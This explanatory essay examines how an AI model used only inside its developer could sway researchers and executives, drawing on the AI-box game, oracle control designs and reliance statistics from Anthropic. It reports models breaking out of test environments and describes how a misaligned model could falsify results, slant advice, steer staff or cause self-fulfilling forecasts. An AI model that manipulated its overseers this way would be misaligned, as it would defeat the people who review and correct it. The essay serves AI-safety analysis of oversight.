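# How an AI system used only inside its developer could influence the world through staff and executives

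## What would it mean for an AI system to act through its developer's people?

Companies that build advanced AI systems usually use them internally before anyone outside can. Engineers ask these systems for code, researchers ask for help with experiments, and managers ask for drafts and advice. Such a system may be able to do nothing except produce text for employees to read. People in AI safety disagree about how much it could still influence the world, because employees act on what they read, and some of them decide how to train the next system or when to put a product on sale.

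Suppose a model runs on a computer with no network connection. A researcher at the company asks it which of two methods she should use to train the next model. She gets back a page of reasons to use the first, and starts a training run that will occupy thousands of chips for a month. An executive asks whether to release a product in March or June, gets an argument for March, and moves the date. If both would have chosen differently without the model, it has changed how the company trains its next model and brought the product to the public three months sooner, despite having no direct access to anything outside its own computer.

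In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The example better fits a slightly wider definition, in which internal deployment is the use of a system by its developer's own staff, whether or not the system is later released to the public. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of the most capable systems to be used only internally for some or all of their time in service, though they acknowledge that outsiders know little about current practice.

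An actuator is any means by which a system changes the world directly, such as a network connection, a bank account or a robot arm. The model in the example has no actuators, but it does have affordances, which are the things its situation allows it to do. These depend on who reads its output. A member of the public could do nothing with the same page about training methods, but the researcher can act on it by starting a training run. Stix and colleagues describe related ways in which internal systems differ from public versions. Internal systems may have different safeguards and permissions, and companies apply them to especially valuable work, including AI research. A person whose actions carry a system's output into the world is a conduit. The researcher and the executive are both conduits, even if they don't know it and have done nothing wrong.

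A misaligned system pursues goals its developer did not intend. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define misalignment similarly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and they distinguish it from misuse, in which a user intends harm. Saying that a system has goals need not imply that it has a mind, only that its outputs tend to favour one kind of outcome across many situations. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety researchers should pay serious attention to the risk of such systems swaying their developers' employees.

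A system with no actuators is a limiting case, and the events of 2026 showed that real systems are some distance from it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models gained internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies during Anthropic's own tests. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, counts DeepMind and Meta among the developers with similar incidents, though it is a weaker source than the companies' own disclosures. The isolated computer is therefore best understood as a way to separate out what people add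 to a system's influence. The same people also read the output of a system that has network access.

### Persuasion, reliance and advocacy

Suppose the researcher already preferred the second method, and the page of reasons changed her mind. That is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does through argument, information or appeal. The argument may be sound, but it counts as persuasion because it had to overcome a prior view, an interest or a body of knowledge. Any limit on how well AI systems can argue also limits this route, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction applies here. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at talking others into acting against their own interests.

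Now suppose she had no preference, was busy, and started the run after reading only the first line of the answer. She relied on the model, meaning that she acted on its output without checking it fully, whether or not it tried to persuade her. The model had no preference of hers to overcome, so its skill in argument hardly matters. It matters more whether she, or somebody after her, would have noticed a wrong answer. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a capable model might falsify a few numbers, bury inconvenient results or send researchers after false leads, much as the tobacco industry spent decades feeding misleading studies into the debate about smoking and cancer. Researchers in that position would believe they were following their data and would not feel that anyone had persuaded them.

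Executives can rely on a model too, and when they consult it may matter as much as how carefully they check its advice. Stix and colleagues quote Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, describing his new workflow as "I think with AI and work with my colleagues". If decisions are literally made in that order, the model has framed the problem before any colleague sees it. But the remark describes a habit, and doesn't show how much he checks the advice or how often it changes his mind.

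Advocacy begins when a person takes up the system's cause. An executive might come to think that the model deserves wider access inside the company or should not be replaced by a successor, and argue for this in meetings where nobody is consulting the model. He may have been persuaded, grown attached to the model, or already held a similar view. In any case, the influence continues after the conversation ends, through his own words and arguments, and his colleagues hear it as the opinion of someone they know. An advocate also has to understand what he is promoting, whereas someone who merely relies on a model can pass on its influence without realizing it.

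The routes are worth distinguishing because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. Requiring a second researcher to rerun every important experiment would catch a falsified number, but it would be useless in the executive's case, where nothing was hidden and all the figures were correct. Evidence about one route may also reveal little about another. An experiment in which a chatbot changes strangers' opinions measures persuasion, so it provides very little evidence about whether engineers read the code they approve. In practice, one route can also lead to another. A researcher whom a model has persuaded several times with good arguments may reasonably stop reading the arguments.

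### Effect and leverage

Any text that people read can affect what they do, whether or not an AI wrote it. A weather forecast can lead an airport to close, and a printed table of earlier training runs might have led the researcher to the same method. If "influence" meant only that things would have gone differently without the answer, every useful document would have influence, and it would be uninteresting to find that an internal AI system had it too.

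Leverage is narrower. A system has leverage over a decision when its own aims determine the outcome. One way to test for this is a thought experiment in which the question, the facts and the people stay the same, but an equally capable model with different aims replaces the original. If the researcher still chooses the first method, the model's aims did not affect her choice, however large its consequences. If her choice changes to match the aims of whichever model she uses, the model has leverage over it.

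By this test, several alarming cases involve effect without leverage. A model may accidentally misread the data and recommend a poor method, so that the company wastes a month of computing. A model may also be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear. The executive who hoped for March then gets March, but he would have got June if he had hoped for that instead. The outcome follows his wishes, and the model has only made him less likely to reconsider, though that alone can do plenty of damage.

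Deliberate misuse by an insider is different again, because a human's aims determine the outcome. Transformer ranks this among the biggest worries about internal deployment. Stix and colleagues describe two main threat scenarios. One is the undetected accumulation of power through internal systems. The other is loss of control, which can happen when a company unknowingly hands AI research to a system that covertly pursues misaligned goals. Only the loss-of-control scenario requires the system to have leverage of its own.

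Even a model with bad aims has limited leverage. Employees choose the questions, and if an executive asks "March or June?" when neither date would serve the model's aims, the model gains nothing by answering. A request for a draft of next year's research plan gives it far more room to influence the outcome. The model must also work out which answer would serve its aims. This requires predicting what particular people will do with the answer, and the model may have information about only parts of the company. When a misaligned model's aims happen to match its developer's, its advice is as good as an aligned model's would be, so it could give excellent advice for a long time without exercising any leverage.

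This makes leverage hard to observe. The recommendation to release in March reads the same whether it came from an honest reading of the market or from a tendency to favour early release. Telling the two apart would require comparing many of the model's answers, or comparing its advice with that of other advisers who had the same facts. Evidence that staff follow a model's advice establishes that the model has an effect, but establishing leverage would also require evidence that the model has aims of its own and that its answers shift with them.

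### The chain from capability to harm

Whether an AI system can act through staff matters to a wider disagreement about when AI becomes dangerous. In a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis that a long causal chain separates an increase in AI capability from any effect on society. They hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. After a developer has produced a capability, somebody has to build a product around it, users have to learn what the product is good for, and then organisations, and sometimes laws, have to change. Each stage can move only so fast. For example, they report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day.

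For Narayanan and Kapoor the delays are also opportunities, because every stage gives individuals, companies and governments a point at which to intervene. They apply this even to AI that improves its own design, on the ground that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system, where no redesign can reach them. (Narayanan has debated with the researcher Ajeya Cotra whether AI progress has a speed limit of this kind.)

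The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a second, shorter chain, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. Writers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they focus on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep it from gaining power. A system would have to prove reliable in less critical settings long before anyone gave it a role in consequential decisions, they say, and one that took instructions absurdly literally would fail there.

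Influence through staff makes some steps in both chains shorter or unnecessary. The researcher in the example can question the model without a finished product, a training course or a reorganisation of her company. Most of the stages that slow adoption in a hospital or a law firm are short or missing in her case, and her decision reaches the public later, inside the next model. In the second chain, the model does not have to acquire power, because the employees already have it. Nor does anyone have to grant the model access to a consequential decision, since an executive can ask it about a release date even if the company never approved it for decisions about releases. The essay treats a record of good advice on small matters as a filter, but that record would also lead the executive to ask.

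Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception to their argument from slow adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that the argument concerns jobs and the economy, and that an attacker who wants to use AI for harm need not wait for organisations to adopt it. The exception might extend to a misaligned model inside its developer, though they do not draw that inference. The parallel is imperfect because the model, unlike an attacker acting for himself, depends on people who do not share its aims and who have colleagues, budgets and rules around them.

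The incidents of 2026 led them to concede more. In AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that September, they write that they had paid too little attention to safety risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They add that the "rogue" behaviour was discovered while the systems were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which they take as support for their expectation that dangers will emerge gradually. They now accept that serious risk can arise before widespread deployment, but they were responding to breached computers, and their concession leaves open whether misled or converted employees could do comparable damage.

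Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that internal use is deployment. The law may support them, since Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Their thesis survives on this reading, but most of the points of intervention they have in mind are out of reach while a system is used only inside its developer, because customers, outside researchers and usually regulators have nothing yet to examine. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, concludes that safeguards have to address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

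## What do the AI-box game and the oracle debate show?

A once common proposal for keeping advanced AI safe was to seal it in an isolated computer with a single text channel to the outside. Its programmers would let it out only when they were convinced it was harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this would secure the computer but not the people reading its text. He thought a mind much faster and better than a human one would talk them into releasing it. His opponents said they could always refuse, whatever it wrote. In 2002 he proposed that they act out the situation, in what became known as the AI-box experiment.

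### The rules and the results

In the AI-box game, two people talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper with the power to let it out. The gatekeeper wins by refusing until the time is up, and needs no reason to refuse. He can argue, stonewall or drop out of character, as long as he keeps talking. The AI player can lie and use any argument, but he can't offer real money or make real threats. He also controls much of the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say he has provided one, and the gatekeeper can't then say that it killed the patients. Afterwards, both players reveal only who won, unless they agree to reveal more. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who knew what had happened could decide that it would never have worked on them.

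Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean that July. He promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box, and both let him out. He wrote the full rules only after these two games, though he says he had followed the AI player's side of them. His essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began to offer him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, which left him with three wins in five games. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He has disclosed only that he used no clever trick and "did it the hard way".

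Other AI players seem to have done worse. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. He had lost an earlier game, and in September 2013 he announced two more losses. He regards a gatekeeper win as the normal outcome. When he wrote, he could find only one successful AI player besides Yudkowsky and himself, although he believed that people had played a great many games. After some thought, SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released him, no longer endorsed the decision and described it as a phase that had lasted quite a while. Such second thoughts would come too late for a real gatekeeper, or for a researcher who had already started a month-long training run.

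*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes how a software engineer who had been certain that losing was impossible gave in to a housemate after about four hours. In the comments, some readers said they had played gatekeeper and won, one of them easily. Two offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody playing the AI could get past them. Another wondered whether gatekeepers who win as expected don't bother to write about it.

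If AI players' losses are published less often than their wins, the published games overstate how often the AI player wins, and nobody can correct for this because nobody knows how many games people have played. The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, which makes his early wins more striking. SoundLogic was curious about the arguments, and a curious gatekeeper may listen harder than a guarded one. Commenters on the engineer's account suggested that a gatekeeper might give in to make people take AI risk more seriously, or might take a bribe, and no outsider can rule this out without a transcript.

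It's also unclear whether the game is easier or harder for the gatekeeper than the real situation. In an online discussion, *AI box role plays*, one participant expects a real gatekeeper to be harder to convince because the outcome matters to him. Another answers that a role-player who wants to win can ignore everything that happens in the story, whereas a real gatekeeper has to weigh the consequences and might decide that releasing the AI is the better choice. Both points seem partly right, and no published game shows which effect is stronger.

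Another problem is that a human plays the AI. A loss by that human is little evidence of how a more capable system would do, though a win at least shows that the feat doesn't require superhuman ability. The engineer treats his own defeat as weak evidence of this, but the housemate also knew him well, which may have helped more than any general skill in argument. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They support the narrow claim that some people who were sure no text could move them were wrong. Controlled experiments with real systems are a much better guide to how often AI systems change people's minds.

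The rules also let one gatekeeper alone decide whether to release the AI, and he can't consult his real friends or make the AI persuade a committee. Yudkowsky listed committees among the variants others might try. A company can require several people to approve an important decision, so the weakness of having one person decide alone doesn't directly apply to it.

### What the game leaves out

The AI-box game's most important limit as a guide to internal deployment is how its rules define winning. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets him out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper also hasn't lost if he accepts a complex blueprint for a manufacturing device, even if a real AI could obviously use the device to escape. The same is true if he grants a limited internet connection that a real AI could exploit.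 A gatekeeper could agree for two hours to build everything the AI designs, refuse at the end to release it, and still win.

These exclusions suited Yudkowsky's purpose, because he was testing the strong claim that a superior mind could take over a human one through a text terminal, and winning by a trick would have proved something weaker. But the excluded cases are routine at an AI company. A researcher who asks the system which training method to use has, in the game's terms, accepted a blueprint. The same is true of an executive who moves a product launch from June to March on the system's advice. Neither is thinking of releasing the system, and nobody has asked them to, so the resolve that lets most gatekeepers win the game would not protect them.

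Yudkowsky saw the gap, and one of his suggested variants lets the AI player win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a "Trojan Horse gift", with a third person reading the chat to judge whether this has happened. He added that he didn't have time to run anything so complicated. Even this variant would be hard to judge fairly, because the judge would have to decide whether a device that the players invented in a chat, and can't test, contained a flaw that a real engineer would have missed.

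The game closely resembles one decision inside a developer, whether to release a new model, because in both cases people knowingly choose whether to let the AI out. A commenter on the engineer's account points out that staff at the leading companies read what a new model writes and then decide whether to approve it for contact with the outside world. The commenter suspects that many of them overrate their own resistance to persuasion. The game is much less relevant to the thousands of smaller decisions that staff make with a model's help before anybody considers a release. The engineer notes that OpenAI and Google gave their models internet access within months of launching them, so few developers now rely on anything like the original box.

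The gatekeepers' usual success therefore doesn't show that staff are safe from a model's influence, because the game tests an extreme form of persuasion and hardly tests reliance. Yudkowsky's victories don't show that staff are vulnerable either. Talking someone into one dramatic act over two hours takes a different skill from giving a company slanted advice for a year without anyone noticing.

### Oracles, tools and the person in between

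An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Its users want it to be useful where it is, so it is a closer match than the boxed AI for a model that a company's researchers consult every day. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with a system this restricted. The central difficulty, according to *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), is that even a perfectly boxed oracle can still affect the world through its answers. Some of the methods the paper lists, such as bribery, blackmail and feigned benevolence, resemble tactics in the AI-box game. It also mentions answers that subtly change the world in ways that lead to the system's release much later, which would not require a gatekeeper to agree to anything.

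An oracle that works exactly as intended can still be dangerous in the wrong hands because it gives great power to whoever asks the questions, as Bostrom stressed in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern also counts misuse among the problems that remain even when an AI is successfully boxed.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in 2012 that the people worrying about such systems had neglected a more natural design. His example, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no goal that it tries to achieve in the world. It displays a route, and the driver can ignore it.

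*Tools versus agents*, another forum post, quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it in a form people can understand, along with its probable intermediate results and other high-scoring actions. The post gives the example of asking such a system to prevent human suffering. It might come up with two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. An agent that scored killing everybody highest would start doing it, but a person reading a tool's report would see what that plan involved and choose the cure.

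Karnofsky believed that a general AI of this kind was possible and ought to be the default picture of how advanced AI would work, according to the retrospective *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, which also summarises the replies. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky classed the proposed system as a kind of oracle that makes plans, and argued that building one would be far from trivial and that developers would not obviously choose to. Gwern argued that systems limited to computing answers for humans would be less intelligent and less efficient than agents, which gives developers a reason to remove the human. One reply to the retrospective called both camps "fairly wrong", because AI had become very general while remaining extremely non-agentic. OpenAI's internal models have since broken into Hugging Face, so AI is no longer extremely non-agentic. But developers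 still use models as tools, and the same model may both write code on its own and answer an executive's questions.

Karnofsky's picture is still relevant to the executive's question, because a tool's safety comes from the person who decides whether to act on its report. If a researcher studies the alternatives and their likely results, the report is one consideration among several. But if she always starts whichever training run the model ranks highest, the effect is nearly the same as if the model had started the run. Whether a system is a tool or an agent in practice therefore depends on its users' habits as well as its design.

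A careful reader can also miss harms that the report leaves out. She can reject the plan to kill everybody because its description states the harm. But a training method that would leave the next model with a hidden flaw might be described in a way that sounds reasonable, and the same system would have written the list of alternatives and the predictions about each. Karnofsky's format protects her only to the extent that those predictions are honest and complete, or that she can check them without the system's help.

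An answer is an act in the sense that matters here when the system selects it for what the reader will do with it. This distinction between effect and leverage mostly answers the objection that calling answers acts would turn maps and weather forecasts into actors. Karnofsky's tool, by definition, doesn't select its reports for their effect on what the reader does. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that gets its highest reward for escaping and will choose whatever answer brings that about. The two sides could agree about how much an answer can do, but they disagree about whether the systems people build would have any reason to exploit it.

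Shorter answers offer some protection. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that its users have good reason to think safe. In the most restricted version it can say only yes or no, and a single yes or no is very unlikely to free it. The protection weakens as answers accumulate. Suppose five bits is the longest message that users can confidently call safe. Two oracles that each supply half of a ten-bit answer together choose among 1,024 possibilities, and the full answer may be dangerous even if each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want users to check and reward each answer before asking for the next, and the system to pursue only its next reward. Company staff do the opposite when they question a model all day and build on its answers before anyone has checked them.

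Restricting an AI system to a short list of answers also doesn't limit how much depends on its choice. If an executive asks whether to launch a product in March or June, the answer is a single bit, but it moves the launch by three months. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, since its answer would then determine the outcome more than describe it.

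### When a forecast makes itself true

Suppose a bank asks an oracle what share of its depositors will withdraw their money this week, and publishes the answer. In an ordinary week 5% do. If the oracle forecasts 5%, depositors see nothing unusual and 5% withdraw. If it forecasts 90%, depositors fear the bank will run out of money, and 90% rush to withdraw. Both forecasts are accurate. A forecast of 30% would also cause a run, so 90% would withdraw and the forecast would be wrong by 60 percentage points.

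A standard score for a forecast is −(*F* − *o*)², where *F* is the true figure and *o* is the oracle's output, so the best possible score is zero. The forecast of 30% scores −3,600, while the forecasts of 5% and 90% both score zero. A reward for accuracy therefore rules out 30%, but it gives the oracle no reason to prefer 5%, which leads to a quiet week, over 90%, which ruins the bank. If an accident of training determines which of the two it gives, the forecast has an enormous effect but the oracle has no leverage. If the oracle's own aims determine this, it has leverage over the bank without ever saying anything false. An auditor who later compared its forecasts with events would find a perfect record in either case.

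Rewarding accuracy can even favour the bad outcome. Suppose that 3% withdraw in half of ordinary weeks and 7% in the other half, while exactly 90% always withdraw in a run. The best forecast for an ordinary week is still 5%, but it is always off by two points and scores −4. A forecast of 90% causes a run and scores zero. An oracle that maximises its score will now forecast 90%, although it has no goal involving banks or harm to anyone. Gwern lists among the general problems with oracles that a system can make its questions easier by simplifying or controlling what it has to predict. He adds that its answers might also steer users towards easier questions.

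The incentive exists only if training rewards forecasts that people have already read and acted on. A language model that learns to forecast from records written before it existed has no such incentive, because its answers couldn't have influenced those records. The incentive would return if a developer trained the model on the results of the model's own advice. Even without the incentive, a forecast can change the outcome. If a model tells managers that a research project will probably fail, they may move its staff and chips elsewhere and so cause it to fail. A favourable forecast might have brought the project enough resources to succeed.

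### The counterfactual oracle and its cost

Armstrong's reply to the problem is the counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would read its answer. In the version he published with O'Rourke, each answer has a small chance of staying hidden from everyone, which they call an erasure. If that happens, an automatic system later compares the answer with the actual outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

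The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *S* is the accuracy score and *I* is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle has to choose its answer without knowing which will happen. Since it can be rewarded only if there is an erasure, its best answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure, and it can't change that value because nobody will read the answer. In the ordinary week at the bank, it forecasts 5%. A forecast of 90% would be wrong in the only case where accuracy is rewarded, because nobody would read it and it couldn't cause a run. Manipulating the reader brings no reward for the same reason, provided that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic system.

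*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams this with two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in the actual world, but its reward depends only on the other copy, where nobody reads it. The oracle therefore has no incentive to influence the actual world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variation in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so its users don't have to go without real answers.

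The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so a forecast that people do read can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors and customers saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without publicity receives a forecast of 6 and earns 7.8 once the forecast is published. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but never did on published ones. By the same formula, a published forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right, since 4.2 plus 6.3 is 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have learned to forecast 10.5, which would have raised the company's profit by three-quarters.

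This drawback is an advantage for some questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that someone who asks about future risks wants the predictions to be self-defeating, meaning that people hear the warning and prevent the harm. They should therefore ask for a forecast of what would happen if nobody heard the warning.

A counterfactual oracle has no motive to influence people through its forecasts, but the forecasts can still influence them. Suppose a rumour is going round about a bank, and 20% of depositors would withdraw their money this week even if the bank published nothing. The oracle forecasts 20%. Depositors who read that figure may start a run, even though the oracle gains nothing by frightening them. The bank's managers would do better to read the forecast privately and bring in more cash. They would still have to judge what publishing it would do, because the oracle's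 forecast is designed to exclude that effect.

The design also depends on someone being able to score the hidden answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is erased, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second's answer. A question about whether a training run will reach a certain score by Friday easily meets these conditions. A question about which of two training methods is better meets them only if the company is willing to try both without the oracle's advice, which would take a second month of computing. For choices among research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that users of a low-bandwidth oracle could fund its recommendation alongside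 a project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to the difference in results. A draft of next year's research plan has no single outcome to measure, so neither method could score it.

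## How much do AI developers' staff and executives rely on their own models?

Staff rely on a model more when they give it more work and check its output less closely. AI developers publish many figures on how much work staff give to models, but far fewer on how much staff check. By the companies' own counts, AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. At Anthropic and OpenAI, agents (models that carry out long tasks by running code and using tools) now work more hours than the people who direct them. These figures are easy to misread without knowing what each company counted.

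### Code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counted the lines merged to production that it could attribute to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the attribution misses some of Claude's code and because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders had claimed 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code.

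Reports differ on how much of Anthropic's code is written by AI. In January 2026, Fortune reported that the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny no longer wrote any of his own code, while a spokesperson said AI wrote 70% to 90% of code across the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and several articles later reported that he said this had happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it had not.

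Anthropic's latest figure, from the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, is that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The rise from 80% to 90% may therefore partly reflect a different way of counting. The figures for output per engineer are hard to compare for the same reason. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much. An average can rise steeply if a few engineers run very large numbers of agents, even if the typical engineer's output changes much less. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so high numbers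 help it advertise its product, and it acknowledges that several of its internal metrics have not been independently verified.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a blog post reported by Tom's Hardware that AI was generating 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune, found that AI had written about 29% of a sample of American code on the hosting site GitHub. The measures differ, but AI developers seem to hand over much more of their programming to AI than other people do.

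Pichai added that engineers approve the AI-generated code, which leaves open how closely they read it. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of typing it. If their average output really has grown 45-fold, and they spend about as long on code as they did in 2024, the average line now gets about a forty-fifth as much human attention, counting both writing and reviewing. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but the engineer can't have given them anything close to four years of attention.

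Anthropic uses Claude to make up for some of the missing human attention. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. The reviewer is useful for catching accidental bugs but offers less assurance against a misaligned model, because the model that wrote the code and the model that reviews it might share the same unintended aim.

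### What engineers delegate and what they still check

In August 2025 Anthropic studied how its engineers and researchers worked with Claude by surveying 132 of them, conducting 53 interviews and examining usage records, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), a summary of the results, reports that they used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. The usage records give more information about how much staff checked Claude's work. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1, according to *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of notes on the study. Staff stepped in less often even though the tasks became more complex, rising from 3.2 to 3.8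 on a five-point scale.

In the interviews, one engineer, quoted in Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*, said they had become mainly a reviewer and reviser of code. Another imagined a future of answering for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". Like the manager of a large department, someone can be accountable for a hundred agents without having read what they produced. Some engineers also worried that if they left the work to Claude, they would lose the technical skills needed to supervise it.

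Surveys are a poor way to measure how much staff gain from AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then one of the company's newest models, as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, expressed a similar doubt in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

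Usage records avoid this problem, but they don't show why people step in less. Anthropic says its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, even on the most open-ended tasks, and it treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. But staff who had stopped looking closely would also correct Claude less often. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months and reached 76% in May 2026. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections, so a session with an error that both the user and the judge missed would still count as a success.

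The best evidence on checking comes from a newer study of Anthropic's workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents that employees direct interactively were logging six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This estimate doesn't show how much they actually read, but few people can spend half their week reading, so employees almost certainly act on a good deal of output that they haven't read in full. Plenty of that output may not need reading, such as the intermediate steps of a task whose result is easy to test.

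Employees have responded by managing the agents instead of reading everything. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, so people are still involved, but they are now the slowest part of the process and under pressure to answer quickly. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

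Staff also consult each other less about routine problems. Another Anthropic employee regretted the decline of small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script running, because Claude is faster and asking it leaves no favour to return. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that posts to a main internal channel for technical help have fallen, and that one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with troubled experiments. Those conversations were also informal checks, because a colleague who helps with a script may notice that the experiment makes no sense. Anthropic's employees do, however, spend about 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and its technical staff 16% more, according to Inc. Russia, though the company's rapid hiring explains part of the overall increase.

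### Research

Influence over research matters more than influence over code, because a poor choice of experiment may never be noticed, while a wrong line of code often breaks something. It is also harder to measure. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index that grades its AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and oversees the work, but the AI is able to do most of it alone.

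Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous on any of the work the company measured, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

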